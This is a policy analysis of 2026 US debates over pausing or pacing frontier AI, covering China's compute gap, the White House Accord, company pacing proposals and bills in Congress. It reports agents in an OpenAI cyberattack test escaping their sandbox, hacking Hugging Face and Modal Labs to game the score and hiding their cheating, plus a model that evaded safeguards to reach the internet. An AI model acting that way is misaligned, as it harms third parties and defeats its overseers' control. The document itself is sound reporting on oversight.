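Cutting the compute available to American companies would set them back more, though less than it might seem, because each step up in capability needs several times more compute than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year. A company that gave up half its compute would fall six months behind where it would otherwise have been, but the delay would not keep growing. ChinaTalk concludes that such restrictions would erase much of the American lead but probably not all of it. Neither of its scenarios is a complete halt, in which American companies would stop advancing while China caught up. In Gan's model, which does cover a halt, a follower six months behind catches up in a year.

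Trump told *60 Minutes* that China was about a year behind the United States, according to Arab48's *ترامب يقلل من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي ويضع التفوق على الصين في المقدمة* (2026). That is a longer lead than ChinaTalk estimates. He cites American leadership as a reason to keep going, but a longer lead also makes a short pause less dangerous.

Even some who favour a slowdown partly accept the premise. The foreign-policy scholar Hal Brands, in AEI's *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), argues that if the United States is considering a pause, it must seriously pursue reciprocal restraint from China. ChinaTalk, by contrast, concludes from its estimates that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement. The two disagree about how much of the American lead a slowdown would use up, and so about how urgently Washington would need China's cooperation.

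#### A Chinese halt could not be checked

Whether anyone could verify a Chinese halt depends on the compute threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to miss a site of 1,000 advanced chips. Such a site could exceed a limit of 10^24 operations within two weeks but would need more than three years to reach 10^26. A pause on only the largest training runs would therefore be much easier to police, unless China split a run across several hidden sites or found ways to get the same capability from less compute.

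The administration's Action Plan recommends exploring ways to verify the location of advanced AI chips, so that they do not end up in hostile countries. Such a pause would need the same technology, which inspectors could use to confirm that a country's declared chips were where it said they were. It would not work on Chinese-made chips that lack the feature, or if someone found a way to disable it.

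Another policy may make a pause harder to verify. In November 2026 the Commerce Department published interim rules to restrict China's remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. According to the Hindustan Times column, allowing Chinese developers to use such centres may have let Washington see data moving in and out of facilities in friendly countries. If the rules work, Chinese companies will do more of their training at home, where American officials can see less of it. That may be an acceptable tradeoff for slowing China down, but it would be a drawback for an administration that wanted a verified pause.

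#### The risk is manageable

Trump said on *60 Minutes* that the Justice Department would manage the risk. He said officials had warned an executive at a big AI company to prepare for jail, and that the executive then "totally changed everything". IBTimes UK's *Trump Recounts Asking an AI Executive if He Liked Orange* notes that he gave no name, date or specific allegation, and that nobody has corroborated the account. If the account is accurate, the threat worked because someone had told the government what the executive was doing. Such a threat would be less useful when developers had not noticed their own model's dangerous behaviour.

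His administration's documents are less confident. The Action Plan describes the inner workings of frontier systems as "poorly understood" and warns that this makes their behaviour hard to predict. In June 2026 the White House used export-control law to block two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. The episode supports both sides of the debate over slowing down, since it showed that the government could act quickly but also that a company had released models the government judged unsafe.

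The White House has since tried to make the companies' own controls more reliable. On 3 December its AI task force met companies that had signed a voluntary accord, and they agreed to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Some of the controls are supposed to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Trump called the risk manageable before the companies had agreed on dates for these controls, though it may prove manageable once they work.

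In September Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, argued that companies frightened by their own unreleased models could slow down without anyone's permission, and that they had good reason to, since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to massive liability. Events have partly supported him. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying its next large training run by at least six weeks. But Amodei said in the same announcement that only a law would secure widespread compliance. The fear of lawsuits also weakens as the possible harm grows, because a company can lose no more than it owns.

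Trump and Sacks also discount the warnings because of who makes them, though they disagree about the motive. Sacks accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that new rules would protect Anthropic from smaller rivals. Trump asked when any industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Strict rules might protect a company or bankrupt it, but they could hardly do both. If Trump is right that the rules would ruin the companies asking for them, those companies' warnings are harder to dismiss as self-interest.

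The claim that the risk is manageable is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the leader gains a decisive advantage. Bauschard asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength, anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. Trump's argument requires AI to be powerful enough to decide the contest with China but controllable enough for the Justice Department to handle. Both may be true for a time, but as systems grow more capable, the first becomes more plausible and the second less so.

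### Which pause each premise rules out

| Premise | Unilateral pause | Verified reciprocal pause |
|---|---|---|
| The leader gains a decisive advantage | Counts against it: the United States could lose the prize | Counts against it for a country that expects to win |
| China will not stop | Counts against it | Leaves it open: the objection ends if China stops |
| A Chinese halt could not be checked | Counts against it: a pause on trust could turn out to be unilateral | Leaves it open, provided that someone builds the means of checking |
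| The risk is manageable | Counts against it: there is no need to stop | Counts against it for the same reason |

Officials talk mostly about China, but their two objections about China's conduct would not apply to a pause that China observed and the United States could verify. An official with only those two objections would have reason to find out whether such a pause was possible. Vance's answer in 2025 came close to that position.

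The claim of decisive advantage is harder to answer. A country that believes it is winning gives up the victory it expects by agreeing to a mutual halt, even if the other side keeps its word. How much it gives up depends on the terms. A freeze at each country's current level would preserve the American lead, while a common cap at the American level would let China catch up. If a government were less certain of winning, the premise that the advantage is decisive would favour a mutual halt, because a halt would remove the danger of losing.

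Officials rarely have to say which of these objections they would drop. When Douthat asked Vance about an American pause, Vance raised China himself. In November Douthat asked Trump whether competition with China justified accepting the risks, and Trump replied that China would have the technology anyway. No interviewer appears to have asked either man whether he would accept a pause that both countries observed and could verify, and neither has volunteered an answer.

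### Whether November was a change of position

Trump's language softened. In September he had called the fears a hoax and said the only safeguard the country needed was the president's intelligence. By 8 November he did not mind guardrails and was willing to write them with Democrats, who had just won the power to block his legislation. On 20 November, back from a summit in China, he said of super intelligence that the "problem is, it may be too super", and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ reported that he did not say what they would be or when they would apply.

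Trump's willingness to accept some rules was not entirely new. He had told Fox News in September that the country had guardrails, and Vance had left room for safety concerns in Paris. Trump still insisted that rules must not cause the United States to lose its lead. Lautier observes that Trump's December 2025 order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so the only guardrails he accepts are ones that have not yet been written.

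The announcement about Xi was a bigger departure, because before their September meeting Trump had wanted to leave matters where they were. But he had not abandoned the race, and at the same press conference he said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The article also quotes Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, who thinks Washington wants the two countries to manage the risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. That reading fits Trump's speech at the summit in Shenzhen, where he promised to prevent any global regulation that might "control or restrain" the technology, as translated from Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*.

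Trump has changed his position on AI rules slightly, but not his position on slowing AI development. He still says that the United States must win and that the danger is overstated, the two claims that count against a reciprocal pause as well as a unilateral one. Taken literally, his condition about "a deep second position" would allow a pause that left the United States in first place, but he has not said whether he would accept one.

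## Company calls to slow down and the White House Accord

The warnings that Trump called a hoax came from people who build frontier AI. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading companies asked the federal government to help develop ways to slow AI development. In September, several company heads backed a coordinated slowdown, and in late November OpenAI and Anthropic proposed limits on what they and their rivals could build. By early December, they had obtained a short voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and dates for implementing it.

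### The Hugging Face attack and the staff letter

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, could mount cyberattacks. The agents escaped a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two companies, the AI model host Hugging Face and the cloud provider Modal Labs, to get a better score. OpenAI disclosed this on 21 July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to find out how the test was scored. The damage was small, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack had forced the company to pause training. He added that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

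On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*. It launched with 1,134 signatories, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the number as 1,324, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort" to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

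Fortune (2026) found the request's wording careful and slightly vague. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the signatories wanted mechanisms for later use, not a change of pace now. The request is directly relevant to a reciprocal pause, because one objection to such a pause is that nobody could verify that China had halted. A government could fund work on verification without slowing any company down.

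### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. His second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

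He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of continuing access that an employee has. They check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
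3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei was not asking for a pause, and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought the 2023 proposal made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, he argued, are worth studying, and an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. He thus explained what researchers would do with the time, which the 2023 letter had left fairly open, though "an extra year or two" is a loose target for companies to coordinate around.

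According to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ κόντρα στην έκκληση των ηγετών τεχνολογίας για επιβράδυνση της AI*, he asked the government for a "limited" exemption from antitrust law to make the second step possible, since competitors who agree to slow down together may be breaking that law.

Altman agreed within hours that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind linked the essay to an industry standards body he had proposed in July. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could hold new capabilities back from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, did not take up the call, but said that alignment, the work of making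 models reliably do what people intend, could become the limit on how fast Meta scales up.

### Sacks's reply

Trump rejected a slowdown the next day. On the Monday he added that the government already had enormous criminal and regulatory power over the companies, and Republican House speaker Mike Johnson criticised the idea of Congress acting on AI.

David Sacks, who now chaired the president's council of outside science advisers, gave the fullest reply. "People may be surprised by my response: go ahead," he wrote on X on 13 September, in a post quoted at length in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He told Amodei and Altman that their two companies had a duopoly at the frontier, so if they slowed down, the frontier would too. He wrote, "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel." He also told them to stop pretending that they needed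 "a regulatory approval process that supersedes product liability", and that METR was independent when, he said, it had ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. He warned that making their preferred rules a condition of slowing down would look like "blackmail of the public and the political system".

Sacks advised the president and did not enforce antitrust law, but the administration took the same position. When the companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, the administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The term meant that the companies wanted protection from competitors. In a Bloomberg interview on 14 September, Sacks did support regulation in the form of transparency and audit standards, provided that the auditors were truly independent of the AI companies, according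 to 凤凰网科技's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026).

Sacks was right that a company needs no permission to slow down alone. But he also wrote that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", and the companies wanted the exemption so that competitors could make an agreement. Without an agreement, a company that slows down loses ground to the others. His claim of a duopoly also looks weaker now. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last of them leads an index of coding ability. If so, a slowdown by OpenAI and Anthropic would no longer be enough to slow the frontier.

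His objection to an approval process was also hard to reconcile with the administration's actions that summer, when companies were in practice already seeking approval without knowing the criteria. Besides blocking Anthropic's two models, officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. Fortune described these interventions as having few rules and little transparency.

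### What the six companies signed

On 29 September Trump signed the Accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed Biden's commitments in 2023, did not sign. The Accord opens with the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, which is close to Sacks's position. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text, including the four "layers of controls and audits" that the companies promised to set up.

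| Layer | What it checks | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | What models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats; whether they break into computer systems | Which result would oblige the company to stop |
| Internal team | Whether those controls work, and whether staff fix what goes wrong | What the team can do if managers refuse |
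| Outside auditor or evaluator | The same controls, independently | Who chooses the auditor, how it tests and who sees its findings |
| Independent committee of the board | Reports from the team and the auditors, and whether the company has fixed the problems | How soon the company must fix them |

None of the layers limits the size or capability of a model. A company could monitor the hypothetical run of 3 × 10^25 operations, or one a hundred times larger, have an auditor confirm that the monitoring works, and continue the run. The first layer covers training, whereas in 2023 the companies promised only to test models before release. A company might notice a dangerous capability earlier as a result, but the Accord's only instruction for what to do next is to fix the "issues".

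The accord also carries no legal penalty. Trump called the text "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution, in a way". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) notes that the companies apparently may choose their own evaluators and need not publish the findings. The main legal risk, which Arnold & Porter identified, is claims that a company misled customers or investors about its promises.

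The four layers resemble a listed company's financial oversight, with internal controls, internal audit, an outside auditor and a board audit committee. However, financial auditors apply common accounting standards under government oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord establishes no government-appointed auditor or single testing method, and leaves the signatories to write standards at regular meetings.

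The Accord covers part of Amodei's first step. Its auditors assess a company's controls, but they need not have an employee's access. The promise to write standards together overlaps with his second step, but the Accord leaves out the limits on the pace of progress and the antitrust exemption he asked for. It also leaves out the international effort that the staff letter requested.

### The December timetable and the Super Intelligence Force

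At their meeting on 3 December, officials and the six companies set other deadlines besides the end-of-January one for minimum standards. By 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams, hire outside auditors, and announce a roadmap and schedule for technical controls in critical areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. They will also try to hold the first meetings of their board committees by 31 January 2027, according to TNOnline's *EUA* (2026). They will coordinate the work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards they will apply exist.

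The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October, handles the government's side of this work under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is meant to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States the world leader in the technology, according to iDNES.cz (2026). Its mandate gives it no authority to enforce the Accord. Its report is due about 1 February 2027, 120 days after the announcement and a day after the companies' second deadline. If the companies have published minimum standards by then, the report could recommend making them law.

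The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which is one of the better arguments in the Accord's favour. Zuckerberg called it a "significant positive step" that the leaders of every major American laboratory had accepted controls and several layers of audit. Amodei wanted more, but he also wrote approvingly that the Accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to those Anthropic had taken alone. Meta and xAI had offered much less than Anthropic before they signed.

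A report by India Narrative, summarised by the Indian news agency IANS, counters that Washington's strategy will rest on assurances from the companies that build advanced AI systems until the government can assess those systems independently. Axios observed that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were "no new laws, no real enforcement", in an article reproduced in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

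Democrats had faced a similar choice over Trump's June order, which made government review of new models voluntary. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, both welcomed and criticised that policy (Fortune, 2026). A voluntary arrangement is easier to welcome as a first step than as a final settlement, and the minimum standards due in January should show which the Accord is. If the standards specify results that require a company to stop training or withhold a model, the critics' complaint will be much weaker.

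### The companies' own pauses and proposed limits

While the government refused to order a slowdown, some companies did what Sacks had suggested. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described pausing part of its training for two weeks in August and holding its largest planned run until 28 August. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got around safeguards and reached the internet without permission. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI later said this pause had a "real competitive cost" and that the company makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

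On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the pre-training of its next model from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress on security was unsatisfactory. Smaller experiments continue, so the company will make up some of the lost time. It has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News.

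Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable, though safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. According to InfoQ (2026), a technology news site, he argued that even 14 days would prevent the tightest form of recursive self-improvement, in which a new model starts work on its successor as soon as its own training ends. If a company finished such a model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of capabilities research for about an eighth of the cycle, and a 90-day wait for three-quarters of it. Researchers could still use the previous model in the meantime, so the work would slow down but not stop.

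Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out five principles for legislation: the waiting period, risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Companies would assess the risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they release it. Amodei also suggested giving the government the power to block training or releases. That would be a much stronger approval process than the one Sacks had rejected in September.

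OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits would rise as safety measures and human capabilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it was far beyond human understanding.

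OpenAI would set the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A model that gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight, on (geometric) average, has a perplexity of eight, and lower is better. The advantage over a compute threshold is that perplexity measures what the training achieved, and developers can track it during a run. But the figures are comparable only if every company tests on the same text, and a model that saw that text in training will score too well. Perplexity probably also misses much of what a model gains from later reinforcement learning.

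Sacks again called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. He argued that large companies could absorb the fixed costs and that the plan "does not work at all" for the many small custom models that businesses use. A high threshold would largely answer that objection, and Amodei's waiting period already covers only models that advance the frontier. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made an objection that is harder to answer, that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker also quotes his complaint that rules written for companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut others out.

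Neither company supports a pause. Amodei calls one "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. His first reason would not apply to a verified pause that China also observed. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. His answer would help an administration considering a reciprocal pause judge whether the companies would resist it.

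### Whether the auditors could check a pause

Evaluators embedded in a company can see things that satellites cannot. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued that they could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. With access to the records of what each computing cluster is running, they could confirm that a large training run had not begun. Anthropic's delay would make a good trial, because embedded evaluators have already started working there. They would have to distinguish the smaller experiments that continue from a frontier run labeled as something else, mainly by adding up the computation.

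The waiting period would be harder to police. An evaluator would need to know which model each researcher was using and for what purpose, since the same model may help with safety research during those 14 days.

The Accord's auditors only assess whether a company's controls work, which they could do without ever seeing a full list of its training runs or data centres. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have let in the embedded evaluators but haven't given them the full employee-level access they were promised, partly to protect intellectual property. A pause would require the evaluators to see some of the most sensitive information a company has, including what it plans to train next.

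Under the Accord, the auditors also report to a committee of the company's own board and have no duty to tell the government what they find. Amodei's proposed legislation would change this by having government agencies or licensed organisations review the models. American officials might accept such reviews as proof that American companies had stopped, but China would have less reason to, particularly if the companies still chose and paid the auditors.

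## Bills in Congress that would pause, cap or halt development

When Amodei called on Congress to require a waiting period, members had already introduced bills that would go further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would halt frontier training across the United States as soon as it became law. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend work on a particular model for weeks at a time. Neither bill has left committee.

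### From setting a pause aside to testing before release

In 2023 even senators who wanted to regulate AI did not want to pause it. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023 at which Altman testified. Blumenthal argued that the rest of the world, including American adversaries, would not wait, and that safeguards would be better than a pause. Sherman had made much the same argument for the Pentagon two weeks earlier.

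Senators began to doubt that the government could act if a model proved dangerous. The findings of a Senate bill from the 2023–24 Congress cite testimony from a September 2023 hearing that the federal government might lack the authority to respond to extreme security risks from the most capable models. President Biden's executive order in October 2023 did not provide that authority.

Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, on 29 September 2025. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's order, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. It would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a mandatory testing programme for developers. The programme would run standardised and classified tests, attack the models as skilled hackers would, develop ways to contain dangerous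 systems and help Congress assess the risk of superintelligence, according to Congress Docket. It would also draw up options for government oversight, up to nationalisation. The programme would last seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to BillTrack50.

The bill would prohibit anyone from deploying a covered system without complying with these duties, with a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations, according to the copy of the text on Congress.wiki. A company would have to submit its model for testing and hand over information about how it trained the model, but the model would not have to pass. If the tests went badly, the department would report the risks and suggest safety measures, and the company could still release the model. The prohibition would not apply to training. The minimum fine comes to $365 million a year, which would deter a small company much more than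 one spending billions on each generation of models, although a court could set a higher fine.

### What the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would stop

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill on 3 September 2026, nine days before Amodei's first essay, and introduced it later that month as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. The bill would impose a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce both.

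The House bill generally defines an advanced system as one trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The hypothetical run of 3 × 10^25 operations would therefore have to stop, although it is too small to fall under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. The new department's secretary would adjust the threshold every year, which could become the most important power in the bill. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would exempt the hypothetical run, and even runs thirty times its size, without formally ending the pause.

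During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, and companies could not deploy unreleased systems. The bill would not automatically prohibit people from using existing chatbots, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

The rule against modifying models could prevent companies from fixing faults in them, which the sponsors presumably do not intend. Companies often retrain a model after release to correct a fault, for instance when users find a way to make it help with a cyberattack. The Standard mentions no exception for such repairs. The pause would also obstruct some of the safety research that Amodei wants more time for, because researchers often retrain a model to find out what changes its behaviour.

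The restrictions The Standard lists also leave out internal use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models OpenAI had already trained. A pause starting the day before the attack might not have prevented it, but one starting a year earlier probably would have.

### How the pause would end

The bill sets no end date for the pause, which would last until the new department was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. Both conditions could take a long time to meet. The president would have to nominate a secretary, the Senate would have to confirm one, and the department would have to recruit specialists whom AI companies pay very well. It would also have to write rules for a technology that still lacks agreed safety tests. After Biden's order, the Commerce Department took eleven months to propose a permanent reporting rule, a far simpler task, and never finished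 it.

If the department needed more than a year to open fully and China kept developing AI, Gan's model implies that the United States would lose its lead before the pause ended.

The length of the pause would also depend on who was in office. An administration that disliked the pause could hire quickly, issue thin rules and declare the conditions met, while one that wanted a longer halt could leave posts vacant. Senators who opposed the whole plan would prolong the pause if they refused to confirm a secretary. "Fully staffed" is a strange test because government departments nearly always have vacancies. A fixed end date that only Congress could extend would be easier to plan around, but it would remove the pressure on officials to finish the rules.

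### Defining superintelligence

Within three weeks, the sponsors changed the definition of the systems that would be permanently banned. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary from early September by Bernie Sanders's Senate office, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. When the sponsors introduced the bill, a system had to exceed human performance "across most domains", according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover AI capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

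Under the earlier wording, a model that wrote, translated and programmed as well as most people could arguably have counted as superintelligent already. The later wording avoids that result but does not specify whose performance a system must exceed. A model might know more than an average adult about almost every academic subject and still know less than a specialist in each. It is also unclear how to count domains such as law and mathematics. A system could exceed human performance in more than half the domains on a short list but in far fewer than half on a longer one.

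Testing whether an AI system could disempower humanity is harder still, because nobody can safely run the experiment. Evaluators would have to infer the answer from narrower abilities, such as breaking into computers, persuading people and evading shutdown.

A company often learns what a model can do only after training it, so it could build a prohibited system by accident. The bill partly addresses this by also banning systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify its own functions.

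These precursors should appear before superintelligence, and some may already have. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents in the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their cheating and coordination. Read literally, a ban on systems with a capacity to deceive could cover models that companies use today. The sponsors' release suggests a softer approach for some dangerous capabilities, with the department supervising their removal. A company might then keep its model after retraining it, though proving that a model can no longer deceive people is much harder than catching it doing so.

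### Licences and penalties

After the pause, the bill would require companies to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and to get its final approval before releasing one to the public, according to Roll Call. Tom's Guide reports that companies would also need authorisation to develop such models, and that the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or made inoperative. This licensing system would be a much bigger change to the industry than a pause of a year or two.

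A company that broke the rules could lose its authorisation and the intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation. The sponsors also threaten a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as forced dissolution. People who recklessly breached certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, and others could be banned from working in the industry for ten years.

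The sponsors compare the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is as dangerous as they think. But someone who builds a bomb knows what it is, whereas an engineer may not know that a training run will produce a prohibited system. A recklessness standard normally protects people who had no reason to expect the harm, but it would protect engineers less here because the definition is so loose that prosecutors and juries would have to decide what the engineers should have expected.

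### No condition about China

The bill would make it US policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world by seeking international agreements, coordinating with allies and using tools such as export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on the agreements. These provisions concern only the ban. The sponsors' summaries and the press accounts describe no link between the pause and China's conduct, so American companies would have to stop whether or not Chinese ones did. The summaries and press accounts also don't mention any power for the president to lift the pause if China raced ahead, or to extend it if China agreed to join.

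On the day the bill was introduced, Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. According to Roll Call, he replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument for compulsory safety rules, but it does not explain why American companies should stop while Chinese companies continue. Drug companies and airlines must also obey domestic rules that do not apply to foreign competitors, but regulators do not usually close the whole domestic industry until a new agency is ready.

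Some of the statements the sponsors cite support a slowdown only if other countries join. To support an earlier bill against new data centres, Bernie Sanders's Senate office quoted Hassabis and Amodei in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. Hassabis had said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were pausing too. Amodei was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. The bill would bind only the United States.

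Sanders also wanted Trump to use Xi's visit to Washington that week to seek joint restrictions on AI, among them a prohibition of superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". A reciprocal pause would need inspections, but Khanna did not mention a pause in his statement.

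### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would instead let frontier development continue unless officials found that a particular model posed an imminent danger. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The office of Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a guide to the bill, *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

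The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes as well as the original run, so a developer could not stay below the threshold by moving computation to a later stage. The hypothetical run would fall outside the bill under either method of counting. A new under secretary of commerce could raise the threshold but not lower it. This seems a mistake, because the same provision requires the official to consider improvements in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the threshold. If a dangerous model became possible at 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

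Duties increase with a company's size:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an annual independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
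| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

Critical safety incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Ordinary violations carry civil penalties of up to $1 million a day.

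The verifiers would have stronger powers than the auditors in the White House Accord. They could see unredacted records at any time, and the government would license them only if they had shown their independence from the AI industry. An official would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately safeguarded, unless the verifier had identified the fault and the company had failed to fix it. However, safeguards would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, so a verifier who expected enormous benefits could accept a considerable chance of catastrophe.

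The power to halt development is in section 8. It works in this order:

1. The commerce secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier who reaches that conclusion must refer the model to the secretary within 72 hours.
2. The secretary can issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model's development, deployment or internal use. The company first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to wait. The order expires after 45 days.
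3. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
4. The company can demand a fast hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to federal court in Washington.
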